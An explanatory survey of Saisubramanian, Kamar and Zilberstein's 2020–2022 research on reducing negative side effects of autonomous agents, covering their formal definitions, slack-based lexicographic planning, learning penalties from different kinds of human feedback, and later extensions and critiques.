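# Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein on reducing the negative side effects of autonomous agents

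## What the papers mean by a negative side effect

An autonomous agent, such as a household robot or a self-driving car, chooses its actions using a model, a simplified description of its surroundings that covers what its designers thought relevant to its task. No such description is complete. A *negative side effect* is an undesired effect of the agent's action that the model leaves out and that occurs in addition to the effects the designers intended. Between 2020 and 2022, the computer scientists Sandhya Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Shlomo Zilberstein published a series of papers on agents that complete their task but cause such effects along the way.

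The papers' running example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the fullest account of the work, gives the robot a model that includes everything that affects travel time. The model's designers did not think to include the effect of pushing the box over a rug. The quickest route crosses the rug, so the robot acts correctly according to its model when it takes that route and dirties the rug.

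That model is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual mathematical form for problems in which one decision follows another. A *state* describes the situation at one moment: in the experiments, the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. In each state the agent picks an *action*. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a *reward* function R(s, a) scores the action. For the box-pushing robot every action costs one unit of time. A *policy* π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and its value from a given state is the immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever follows:

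V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *primary policy* is the best policy for the assigned task, computed from the agent's model without considering side effects. The robot in the experiments registers what surface it is on, but its reward function includes no penalty for dirt.

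### The authors and the papers

Saisubramanian earned her doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and then joined Oregon State University. Zilberstein is a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who works on automated planning. Kamar was at Microsoft Research when the papers came out. She left Microsoft after more than 20 years and in September 2026 became chief technology officer of Turing, a company that supplies data and training environments to AI laboratories, according to Turing (2026).

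The series began in May 2020 with *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), a three-page abstract at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. It proposed treating the task and the side effects as two ranked objectives, with the agent learning about the side effects from feedback. The abstract plots results for one simulated problem, a car driving among puddles. A full paper, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), followed at IJCAI, a large general AI conference. It added the finding that different kinds of feedback bias what the agent learns in different ways. According to the slides of Saisubramanian's 2021 talk, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, the full paper won a Distinguished Paper Award.

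Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar also surveyed the field in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, which they first posted in August 2020 and revised until October 2021, before *AI Magazine* published it. Their 2022 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* brings together the formal definitions and two remedies: learning from feedback, and environment shaping, in which a person makes small changes to the agent's surroundings. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein had introduced environment shaping in a 2021 paper without Kamar.

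### The formal definitions

The definitions start from a *trajectory*, written ζ, which is the sequence of state and action pairs that the agent passes through on a run. In the JAIR article, Saisubramanian and colleagues define a negative side effect as an event that occurs when the agent executes a certain trajectory in a certain environment, with a probability given by a function N:

N : Z × ℰ → [0, 1]

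Here Z is the set of trajectories and ℰ is a finite set of environments, so N(ζ, E) is the probability of the side effect when the agent follows ζ in environment E. In the rug example, N is 1 for any trajectory that pushes the box across the rug and 0 for all others. If the rug is removed, N is 0 for the same movements, so the formula has to include the environment. If an agent can do several kinds of harm, each has its own function. The agent may know none of these functions, but Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein assume that a user can estimate N by watching the agent.

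A penalty function, separate from N, measures how bad the event is. It scores a trajectory in an environment and depends on a parameter θ for the user's tolerance. Two households with the same robot and the same rug would have the same N but could have different penalties. The 2020 abstract used a single function for the expected severity of each action in each state. The later split is an improvement because it separates how often a side effect happens from how much anyone minds it. But the definitions make the user the only judge of harm, so if a car soaks a pedestrian, the car's user decides how much that counts.

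A side effect is *Markovian* when it appears immediately after a single action in a state, regardless of what came before. The trajectory is then a single state-action pair, ζ = {(s, a)}. Dirt on the rug is Markovian, but a rug wearing through after fifty crossings would not be, because that harm depends on the history. A state is *susceptible* if some action in it has a Markovian side effect.

The last definition distinguishes avoidable side effects from unavoidable ones. A side effect is *avoidable* in an environment E if some policy completes the assigned task and N(ζ, E) = 0 for every trajectory ζ that the policy can produce. Otherwise it is *unavoidable*. A robot can avoid dirtying a rug in the middle of the room if it can go round it, but it cannot avoid dirtying a carpet that runs from wall to wall. A side effect counts as avoidable however much avoiding it hurts task performance.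 If the way round takes ten times as long, dirtying the rug is still avoidable, although the user might prefer a dirty rug to the wait. *Slack*, a limit on how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects, accounts for that preference.

### Seven ways to classify a side effect

The survey sorts side effects by seven properties, most of which are easiest to grasp from its examples.

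| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car that misses a construction worker's hand signals is at the critical end |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Repainting removes marks on a wall; nothing restores a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Dirty rugs are common where rugs cover most of the floor |
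| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips scratches the wall only some of the time |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors may or may not pick up the scratch |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | The dirty rug does not stop the delivery of the box |

An agent may detect that it has scratched a wall without knowing that anyone objects to scratches, so better sensors alone will not fix the problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that if a person provides that objection as feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that lead to the harm. An agent that must identify side effects by itself needs far more general knowledge of the world.

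Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein conjecture that many side effects are moderately severe, bad enough to need attention but too minor to justify taking a product out of service. They point to some real incidents. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that surfaced only after the product reached Asia. Such incidents do not show how side effects are distributed across this range, and at the time researchers were testing their methods almost entirely on toy problems. They therefore set up a public repository of cases from news reports and scientific papers. According to Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* page, each entry records the setting, the side effect, the place and the date. They hoped the collection would help researchers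 see which of their assumptions hold in practice, and the survey invited readers to send in their own cases.

### Which side effects the methods cover

The two remedies apply to a much smaller class of side effects than the taxonomy describes. The JAIR article covers only side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, that are deterministic (they always occur when the agent takes certain actions in certain states), and that do not prevent the agent from completing its task. Learning from feedback also requires the effect to be Markovian, while environment shaping can handle effects that build up over a trajectory.

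The limit on severity follows from the agent's design, which puts the task first and reduces side effects only within the slack. That ranking would be unacceptable for a car that endangers road workers. In such cases, the authors would redesign the model and test it thoroughly before redeploying it. They focus on lesser harms because, they say, developers generally test for catastrophic failures before deployment. The papers assume this about industry practice and do not examine it.

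The assumption of determinism is less restrictive than it looks. One state in the agent's model may correspond to several real situations, some worse than others, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say their methods extend to this case if the planner uses the average penalty across those situations, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Side effects and misaligned values

According to the survey, a negative side effect does not prove that an agent has a *value alignment problem*, the term researchers use for unsafe behaviour by an agent whose objective does not match human values. Misaligned systems are more likely to cause side effects, but the box-pushing robot did not necessarily have the wrong goal. The survey gives the example of self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to run into obstacles and stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The objective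 was sound, since passengers do want a car that avoids obstacles, but the software lacked the information that the cars could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Developers later resolved the problem by adding it. The survey also mentions side effects that nobody can avoid. If users learn of one and accept the system anyway, it would be odd to say that the system has the wrong values.

The seagulls support the claim as worded, since ignorance alone was enough to cause trouble, but they are an odd example. A car stuck behind a gull is failing at its own task, so it falls outside the class of side effects the JAIR article covers. The rug is more typical of that class but supports the argument less well. Telling the robot more about rugs would change nothing while its reward function gives no weight to keeping them clean, and the authors' remedy is to add a second reward function that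 does. If the user cared about the rug all along, the original objective left out something the user valued, which looks like a mild case of misalignment. The authors could answer that the objective was right as far as it went and only needed a supplement. That is a fair answer for users who rank the task above the rug.

### The rival approaches

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein contrast their work with three main earlier approaches to limiting side effects. In the first, the agent infers the reward that its designer meant. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward function as evidence about the intended one. Saisubramanian and her colleagues object that this method does not scale to large problems, as its inventors acknowledge, and that changing the main reward of a deployed system requires extensive new testing. In the second approach, Shun Zhang, Edmund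 Durfee and Satinder Singh (2018, 2020) have the agent leave unchanged every feature of the environment that a person might not want altered. If the agent finds no workable plan under those constraints, it asks a human which features it may change. If the side effects turn out to be unavoidable, it stops, which doesn't help a user who wants the job done with as little damage as possible. The third approach penalises the agent for moving the world away from a baseline state, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2019) measure the departure by which states remain reachable. Such a penalty can discourage good side effects as well as bad ones, and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), proposes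 a related method that rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In their survey, Saisubramanian and her colleagues object that this method requires the agent's state representation, the features of the world that its model records, to be rich enough to work out what has changed.

Some of this criticism goes too far. The JAIR article says that all the earlier approaches target avoidable side effects, but the survey's comparison lists only two as limited to these and marks the others, including Krakovna and colleagues' 2019 method, as indifferent to the distinction. The complaint about state representation also applies to the authors' own feedback method, which can work only if the features the agent records correlate with the harm. When they do not, the authors recommend environment shaping, which does not depend on the agent's state representation.

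## How the planner trades task performance against side effects

The agent uses a penalty function, learned from human feedback, to identify harmful actions, but it still has to decide how much delay to accept to keep a rug clean. Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task above avoiding side effects. The agent first works out how well it could do its task if it ignored side effects. Then, among the policies that come close enough to that standard, it picks the one with the lowest penalty.

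The mathematical form is a *lexicographic* Markov decision process, or LMDP. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter counts only when the first letters tie. Under such a strict ranking, the robot would rarely spare the rug, because it would do so only if a route that avoided it were exactly as fast. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, loosened the ranking with slack, a permitted loss on the higher-ranked objective. Their test case was a car that could drive itself only on main roads. When the driver was alert, the planner minimised travel time first, but it could add ten seconds to the expected journey to use roads where the car could take over.

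Saisubramanian and her colleagues build their LMDP by adding to the model the agent already has. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay as they were. The single reward function becomes a pair [R₁, R₂], where R₁ is the original task reward and R₂ is the penalty for side effects. The model also contains the order o₁ ≻ o₂, which puts the task above the side effects, and the slack δ ≥ 0. If V₁* is the best possible task value from the start state s₀, and V₁ᵖ is the task value of a policy p, the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty that satisfies

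V₁*(s₀) − V₁ᵖ(s₀) ≤ δ

In the example on Saisubramanian's slides, the lowest achievable task cost is 10 and the slack is 5, so any cost from 10 to 15 is acceptable.

### Why rank the objectives

The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which the planner multiplies the penalty by some weight and adds it to the task cost. Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer a ranking for three reasons. First, they are interested in settings where the task comes first. Second, the task cost and the penalty may have different units, such as the time to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Third, weighted sums need a lot of tuning and may offer no guarantee of how well the agent will do its task. They add that separate reward functions make the trade-off easier for users to understand, and prevent learning about side effects from corrupting the part of the model that developers have already tested.

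The better argument for slack is the guarantee it provides. A planner that respects the slack cannot lose more than δ on the task as modelled, whatever the penalty function contains, including mistakes. The argument from units is weaker, because someone still has to decide how much time a clean rug is worth. Slack does make that decision more convenient, since a user can probably answer "how much longer may this take?" more easily than "how many seconds equal one unit of dirt?"

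Ranking the objectives can also select policies that no weighted sum would. Wray and colleagues prove this with a small problem in which the order of the objectives in one group of states is reversed in another. The side-effects work uses one order throughout, but the same thing can happen there. Suppose a robot can take six steps with a penalty of 10, eight steps with a penalty of 6, or ten steps with no penalty. With a slack of 2, it takes the eight-step route. No weighted sum selects that route, because it beats the shortest one only if the weight on the penalty is above 1/2 and beats the longest one only if the weight is below 1/3.

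The extra computing time compared with a weighted sum is usually modest. On a road map of part of Boston, Wray and colleagues' planner needed about 11,500 seconds, while a weighted sum needed 10,600. On their Austin map, though, the planner took more than four times as long as a weighted sum. Better results than a weighted sum's are harder to demonstrate. When Saisubramanian and colleagues gave a weighted-sum planner a perfect model of the side effects, it sometimes did about as well as their ideal agent, which knows every side effect in advance, but it did poorly with a learned model.

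### Computing the slack

A user can simply choose δ. Saisubramanian and her colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds the smallest slack with which the agent can avoid side effects altogether:

1. Solve the original model for the task alone and record the expected value from the start state.
2. Disable every action that has a side effect, by setting its transition probabilities to zero.
3. Solve the task again with the actions that remain.
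4. Return the absolute difference between the two values as δ. If no solution remains, return infinity.

The second solution is the best the agent can do without causing harm, so any smaller slack would rule it out. This holds only if the planner solves both models exactly. The user has to set the slack when the computed value is infinite, which means that the side effect is unavoidable, or when it is more than they will tolerate.

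Suppose the robot's goal is six steps straight ahead across a rug, and going around the rug takes eight steps because the robot has to step sideways at the start and back at the end. Each step has a cost of 1. The algorithm's first solution crosses the rug at a cost of 6. The algorithm then disables pushing the box over the rug, and its second solution has a cost of 8, so δ = 2. With a slack of 1, the robot has to cross the rug, but with a slack of 2 it can take the detour, and it does because the detour has no penalty.

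This calculation does not depend on the severity of the harm. Step 2 disables an action whether it leaves a faint mark or ruins a carpet, so a trivial side effect can produce a large slack.

### From one limit to a rule for each step

So far δ has been a limit on the whole journey. Wray and colleagues' planner works state by state, so it needs a limit on single actions. Let Q₁(s, a) be the task value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible for the task afterwards. When the planner turns to side effects, it keeps an action only if

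max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η, where η = (1 − γ)δ

The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the state. The factor (1 − γ) comes from the worst case, in which the agent gives up η at every step forever. Its total loss is then η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

This rule fits badly with the slack algorithm, as the published formulas show when applied to the rug example with γ = 0.95, the value in the side-effects experiments. Six steps now cost 1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁵, or about 5.30, and eight cost about 6.73. The algorithm therefore returns δ ≈ 1.43, which makes η about 0.07. But the robot incurs the entire loss of 1.43 on its first sideways step, since every later step of the detour is on a shortest path from where it then stands. The rule therefore rejects the sidestep, and the robot crosses the rug even though the slack was supposed to be just enough to avoid it. For the rule to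 allow the sidestep, the user would have to set δ to about 28.7, which is more than the discounted cost of pushing the box forever without arriving (20).

The same thing happens with other numbers. The discounted losses of the individual steps add up to δ, so η is their weighted average over an endless run. An agent loses nothing after it reaches its goal, so the average is below the largest single loss, and at least one step of the harmless route will always exceed the limit.

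Wray and colleagues present η as a worst-case guarantee and say that users can relax it in practice. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeat the formula but don't mention that it can be relaxed. They also report that agents using the computed slack caused far fewer side effects, which is hard to reconcile with the strict rule. Their planner presumably applied the slack more loosely.

Later in 2015, Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed that policies computed with the per-state rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, according to *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022). Pineda and his colleagues instead treated δ as a single limit at the start state and solved one constrained problem for each objective in turn. This solves the problem in the rug example, but their method had to process every state. Miura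 and colleagues made it faster by searching only the relevant states. On an open racetrack with 74,636 states, their search generated fewer than 5,000. They also found that the per-state rule tended to produce sudden jumps in performance as they varied η, while the single limit gave smoother trade-offs.

Under a single limit, the best policy may choose between routes at random. With a slack of 1 and no discounting, the robot could toss a coin between crossing the rug and taking the detour. Its expected journey would be seven steps, which is within the limit, and it would dirty the rug half as often as if it always crossed. In the earlier case with three routes, a coin toss between the shortest and the longest has an expected length of eight steps and an expected penalty of 5, compared with 6 for the middle route. Finding the best policy without chance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method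 does it efficiently in general. Miura and colleagues note that policies without chance can still be useful when people need to understand what the agent will do. A household might well prefer a robot whose route it can predict.

### The slack experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of slack on two simulated problems, each with five layouts on a 15 × 15 grid. In one, a robot pushes a box over surfaces that carry a penalty of 10, 5 or nothing. In the other, a car drives among puddles. Each fast move counts 1 against task performance, and each slow move counts 2. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise. The car can avoid every splash by slowing down.

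The researchers ran their algorithm on layouts with avoidable side effects, then gave the agents between 40% and 100% of the slack it returned. The agents had already learned their penalty functions from either 7,000 queries to a simulated human or 100 episodes of exploration. As the slack grew, the average penalty tended to fall, while the average cost of the task changed little.

When side effects are unavoidable, the algorithm returns infinity, so the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost because the slacks computed for avoidable effects were typically within that limit. They ran this test only on box-pushing, since the car can always avoid side effects by slowing down. The choice is reasonable for a first experiment, but the delay needed to avoid a side effect doesn't show how much delay is worth accepting to reduce one that can't be avoided.

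The 15% figure also shows that avoiding harm in these layouts required little sacrifice in task performance. The detour in the rug example adds a third to the journey, and the paper's argument for slack includes a detour that takes ten times as long. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cases in which users would find the choice difficult.

### Objections to the formulation

The slack algorithm disables actions that cause side effects, which requires knowing which actions those are, but the method is for agents that start without this knowledge. Saisubramanian and her colleagues answer that the agent runs the algorithm after it has learned which actions cause side effects. Any errors in what it has learned then affect the slack, which may be too small if the agent has missed a side effect, or too large, even infinite, if it wrongly believes that a harmless action does damage.

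The agent will also use all of its slack for a tiny reduction in side effects. In one of the paper's examples, a slack of half the task's value avoids all side effects, while a slack of a quarter leaves an expected penalty of three units. The computed slack is the larger one, even if a penalty of three units matters to no one. When two policies have the same penalty, the planner chooses the one that is better for the task, but any reduction in the penalty outweighs any delay within the limit. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein accept that many users would not want this trade. They suggest showing users solutions for a range of slack values and letting them pick, which seems the right remedy, though it loses some of the convenience of an automatic answer.

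The authors exclude safety-critical harm from these papers, but say that the ranking may have to change in such cases so that the agent puts avoiding the harm first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe good performance subject to a safety constraint as a natural use of ranked objectives, which is nearly the reverse of the side-effects papers' order. The original LMDP could have handled both kinds of harm in one model, because it lets the order depend on the state. In Wray and colleagues' driving problem, for example, reducing fatigue takes first place once the driver is tired. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein left that feature out and used a single order. Saisubramanian later returned to the idea in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025),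 which studies agents that meet several contexts, each with its own ranking. A car could then put speed first on an empty road and pedestrians first near a crossing, if it can tell which context it is in.

The last objection is that the user, who already judges how bad a side effect is, may also set the slack. This is appropriate when the harm is to the user's own rug, but when a car splashes a pedestrian to save time, the passenger benefits at the pedestrian's expense. If the passenger allows no slack, the car will splash people whenever that is the fastest way to drive, however high the penalty for splashing. Even when a side effect is unavoidable, a user cannot accept it on a pedestrian's behalf.

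Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, argue that an agent needs to take explicit account of its effects on others. They generalise earlier methods, which rewarded an agent for preserving its own ability to complete tasks or gain reward, and test their version in simple grid worlds. The ranked formulation could address the concern differently, because its mathematics doesn't require the owner to set the penalty and the slack. For example, a city could set both for every car on its streets.

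### Several agents at once

Some side effects appear only when agents act together. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of robots pushing boxes in adjacent rooms, where one robot on a noisy floor is no trouble but several at once are too loud. The penalty depends on the robots' joint actions, so no robot can work it out from its own actions alone.

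Their method extends the ranking with Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Each robot learns its own task independently, discards the actions that fall outside its slack, and sends its neighbours a list of those that remain. The robots then jointly choose the combination with the lowest expected penalty. They do not need to share their task models, but the method assumes that the designers already know which groups of robots can cause side effects together.

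The single-agent slack algorithm is hard to extend to teams, because a side effect that one robot cannot avoid alone may be avoidable if another robot waits, and it is unclear how to divide the slack among the robots. Choudhury and colleagues therefore tried a range of slack values. With six box-pushing robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, compared with about 50% when each robot learned separately from an equal share of the joint penalty. With seven robots, the reduction reached 90%.

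In the tests, teams of four to six coordinating robots used about 3% to 7% of their slack on average, and teams of seven used 36%. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the low use of slack to the per-state rule, which they took from Wray and colleagues and describe as conservative.

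## Learning from human feedback which actions are unacceptable

The planner needs a penalty for every action in every state, but a newly deployed agent has none. Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent learn them in three steps:

1. The agent collects examples of actions together with their penalties, either from a person or by exploring.
2. It fits a statistical model to the examples, which predicts penalties for states and actions that the examples don't cover.
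3. It plans again, using the predicted penalties as its second reward function and staying within the slack.

The statistical model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers choose its settings by trying random combinations and keeping the one with the smallest squared error on data held back from fitting. They use a random forest because penalties are numbers on a continuous scale, and they note that any regression method would work.

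The model takes a few features of the state as input. For the box-pushing robot, these are whether it is pushing the box and what surface it is on. For the car, they are its speed and whether a puddle or a pedestrian is near. The inputs don't include position, so whatever the agent learns about one rug applies to every rug. This let Saisubramanian and colleagues train the agent on one grid and test it on five others with different routes, puddles and pedestrians in the driving experiment of their 2020 abstract.

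### Where the examples come from

The researchers compare six sources of feedback. In the table, k is a fixed penalty, which they set to the highest penalty in the problem.

| Source | What happens | What the agent records | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The agent picks a state and an action at random, and a person gives the exact penalty | That penalty | Nothing, if the person's number is right |
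| Strict approval | The person judges randomly chosen actions and rejects all that have a side effect | 0 if approved, k if rejected | Mild effects look as bad as severe ones |
| Lenient approval | The same, but the person rejects only actions with severe side effects | 0 if approved, k if rejected | Mild effects look harmless |
| Corrections | The person watches the agent follow its primary policy, stops it before an unacceptable action and names a better one | k for every action in that state except the one named; 0 for actions the person lets pass | Harmless alternatives get a penalty |
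| Demonstrations | The person performs the whole task a few times | k where the primary policy would have acted differently, 0 where it would have done the same | Any difference in route looks like a side effect |
| Exploration | The agent tries random actions with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and otherwise follows its primary policy | The exact penalty | It learns nothing about places it doesn't visit |

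Only random queries and exploration preserve the severity of a side effect. The other sources record only a penalty of zero or k, so the agent may take the more harmful of two routes. For example, if one route crosses four cells with a penalty of 5 each and another crosses three cells with a penalty of 10 each, the true totals are 20 and 30. With k = 10, an agent that learns from strict approval counts 10 for every cell, estimates the totals as 40 and 30, and takes the second route, which is more harmful.

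Corrections cause a different error. Suppose a car in a puddle can move in four directions at two speeds. If the person stops it and tells it to drive slowly straight ahead, the agent penalises the other seven moves. Four of those are fast and would splash, but the remaining three are slow and harmless. The agent also records a penalty of zero when nobody interrupts it, so if the person misses a harmful action, the agent learns that it is acceptable.

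Demonstrations can mislead the agent even when the person makes no mistakes. Suppose someone shows the box-pushing robot how to avoid the rug by turning aside a cell or two before it. The primary policy would have continued straight, so the agent penalises pushing the box across bare floor. Because the person never pushes the box onto the rug, the agent gets no examples of what happens there.

The sources of feedback also differ in how much effort they require from people. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein acknowledge that hardly anyone could give an exact penalty for a randomly chosen situation. Approving or rejecting an action is easier, but a single action out of context reveals little about what the agent is doing. Corrections require someone to watch the agent all the time. Demonstrations are less work, and exploration needs no supervision. But random actions can be dangerous in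 the real world, so the authors suggest exploring in a simulator, where a designer has to specify the penalties beforehand. A designer can only do that after learning of the side effect, so exploration cannot discover a harm that nobody has noticed.

### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the six sources on the same box-pushing and driving problems as in the slack experiments, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and acting. Simulated people gave the feedback immediately and without mistakes. This time the researchers varied the amount of feedback, up to the 7,000 queries or 100 episodes used in the slack experiments.

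They used three baselines. An oracle agent with perfect knowledge of the side effects set the lowest penalty anyone could expect, and an agent that learned nothing set the highest. The third agent used a weighted sum of its task reward and Krakovna and colleagues' 2019 penalty, applied here to deviations from the result of taking no action. The researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, 0.8.

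When side effects were avoidable, corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval had greatly reduced side effects by 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it gave the agent no information about mild effects. More demonstrations did not always help, though demonstrations were still better than no feedback. This was partly because the demonstrator ignored the agent's slack, so the acceptable action could be one that the agent was not allowed to take. Exploration worked after a reasonable number of episodes at all three rates.

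However, sample counts understate the effort of giving corrections. A correction and an approval each count as one item of feedback, but the person giving corrections has to watch the agent the whole time. The feedback budgets are also large for a household. At five seconds an answer, 500 questions take about 40 minutes and 7,000 take nearly ten hours.

When side effects were unavoidable, strict approval did worse, because the agent then has to choose the lesser harm and strict approval doesn't show which one that is. Demonstrations caught up with the other sources, probably because a demonstrator with no route that avoids side effects has to push the box over a surface that matters, which gives the agent examples of doing so.

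The weighted-sum agent's poor results are weak evidence against Krakovna and colleagues' method, because the agent used an altered version of it. The original relies on assumptions that don't hold in Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's setting, so they measured deviation with a model learned from random queries.

Saisubramanian and colleagues trace many of the differences to *sampling bias*, which arises when the examples come disproportionately from some parts of the environment. They mapped where each source's examples came from in the driving problem. Random queries and approval covered the grid most widely. Corrections, demonstrations and exploration produce examples along routes, so each example resembles the one before it. Exploration covered the least ground, mostly near the primary policy's route, yet it performed well. They attribute this to the agent having to pass through that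 area to do its task, which makes side effects there matter most. This should hold when the best detour stays close to the original route, but an agent that needs a long detour would have to guess which actions along it are acceptable.

The learning problem was easy. The box-pushing robot is either pushing or not, on one of three surfaces, which makes six combinations of features. The car has at most eight. Any reasonable regression method should learn so few cases from 500 random examples. The experiments are therefore a fair test of how different kinds of feedback mislabel or miss actions, but they show little about how much feedback a robot would need in a real house.

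### When the agent records the wrong features

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the features on which the side effects depend. The robot's model kept only whether it was pushing the box, and the car's model kept only its speed. Both then learned less well from every source of feedback, because the same description could now apply to a harmless or a harmful situation. If the robot receives a penalty of 10 for pushing the box in one place and zero in another, but its model doesn't record the surface, it can only learn an average penalty.

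An average penalty barely helps an agent choose a route. If every push has the same penalty, the route with the fewest pushes has the lowest total penalty, and that is usually the shortest route, straight across the rug. Similarly, a car that has information only about its speed would slow down wherever its slack allowed, whether or not there was a puddle.

The method's most serious limitation is that learning can fail when the agent's state lacks the features needed to predict side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein call the features they removed irrelevant to the assigned task, and say that in many settings an agent's state may include only task-related features. By that reasoning, the experiment in which learning failed is more realistic than the successful ones, which assume that designers who never thought about dirty rugs still had the robot record what it was standing on.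 A robot may record the surface for another reason, such as grip, but designers can't count on this for harms they didn't foresee. For such cases, the authors propose changing the environment instead.

### Side effects that build up over time

Even with the right features, the method can only learn penalties for single actions. A passenger may not mind one splash but object to a car that splashes at every puddle, and no penalty on a single splash captures that. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues presented a method for such cases at the 2023 AAAI conference, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*.

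A finite-state controller is a small network of nodes that serves as a memory. After each step, a labelling function turns what happened into a few true-or-false statements, such as "the car drove fast" and "there was a puddle with pedestrians". The controller moves between nodes depending on those statements, so its current node summarises the journey so far. At the end, it classifies the journey as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. The researchers fit the controller to labelled journeys using expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden nodes and improving the controller's probabilities. With 75 training journeys, an eight-node controller classified 91.4% of new box-pushing journeys correctly. For driving, a seven-node controller trained on 300 journeys classified 89.3% correctly.

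The planner then tracks the agent's state and the controller's node together, and looks for the policy π with the highest task value that satisfies

V* − V(π) ≤ ζ and y(c) ≤ α_c for every category c of side effect

Here V* is the best possible task value, ζ is the slack, y(c) is the expected discounted frequency of side effects in category c, and α_c is the most the user will tolerate.

In one test, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug was a mild side effect and dirtying more was severe. The primary policy had severe effects in 95% of runs. The new method caused no severe effects when the slack was 20% or 25% of the task value, but at 15% it found no solution. A planner with a hard limit on side effects may return nothing, a drawback the ranked planner avoids by always returning its least harmful policy within the slack.

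Srivastava and colleagues also tested the 2020 method on single-action side effects, the kind it was designed for, and it failed there too. Even with perfect knowledge of the penalties, it dirtied the rug in about 97% of runs on the 15 × 15 grid. The cause was the per-step slack rule. In a small example, the robot could avoid all harm by wrapping the box at a cost of 5, exactly its total slack, but the rule allowed a loss of only 0.05 at any one step. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein co-authored this result, which strengthens the suspicion that their earlier experiments applied the slack more loosely than the published formula does.

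The controller still needs the right features. Srivastava and colleagues assume that someone supplies the labelling function, and a designer who includes a statement about puddles with pedestrians already has a good idea of what might go wrong.

### Choosing how to ask

Each kind of feedback misses some information, so an agent might do better by combining several. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the agent choose where to ask for feedback and in what format. The formats include approval, corrections, demonstrations, rankings of two actions, and gaze tracking. In some versions of approval and corrections, the person also states how severe the side effect is, which a fixed penalty leaves out.

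The agent groups states with similar features and samples some from each group. It samples more from groups where the latest feedback differed most from its earlier predictions. It then asks for feedback on those states in the format f with the highest score:

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

In the first term, ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in that format, and C(f) is the time or effort it takes them. V_f measures how far the agent's model still differs from the feedback after retraining, so the term favours formats from which the model has learned well. The second term gives a bonus to formats the agent has rarely used. In it, n_f is the number of times the agent has received feedback in that format, t is the current round number, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. One weakness of the score is that V_f is also small for a format that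 merely confirms what the agent's model already predicts. The bonus partly makes up for this by leading the agent to try rarely used formats again.

In four simulated problems, the method caused about as many side effects as the alternatives, or fewer. The alternatives included always choosing the least demanding format and always choosing the one the person was most likely to answer. Of the formats used alone, corrections again needed little feedback. The order of formats also mattered. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot was pushing a box through hazard zones, but after them when it had to avoid breaking vases. A designer could hardly know the best order in advance, which is a good reason to let the agent choose.

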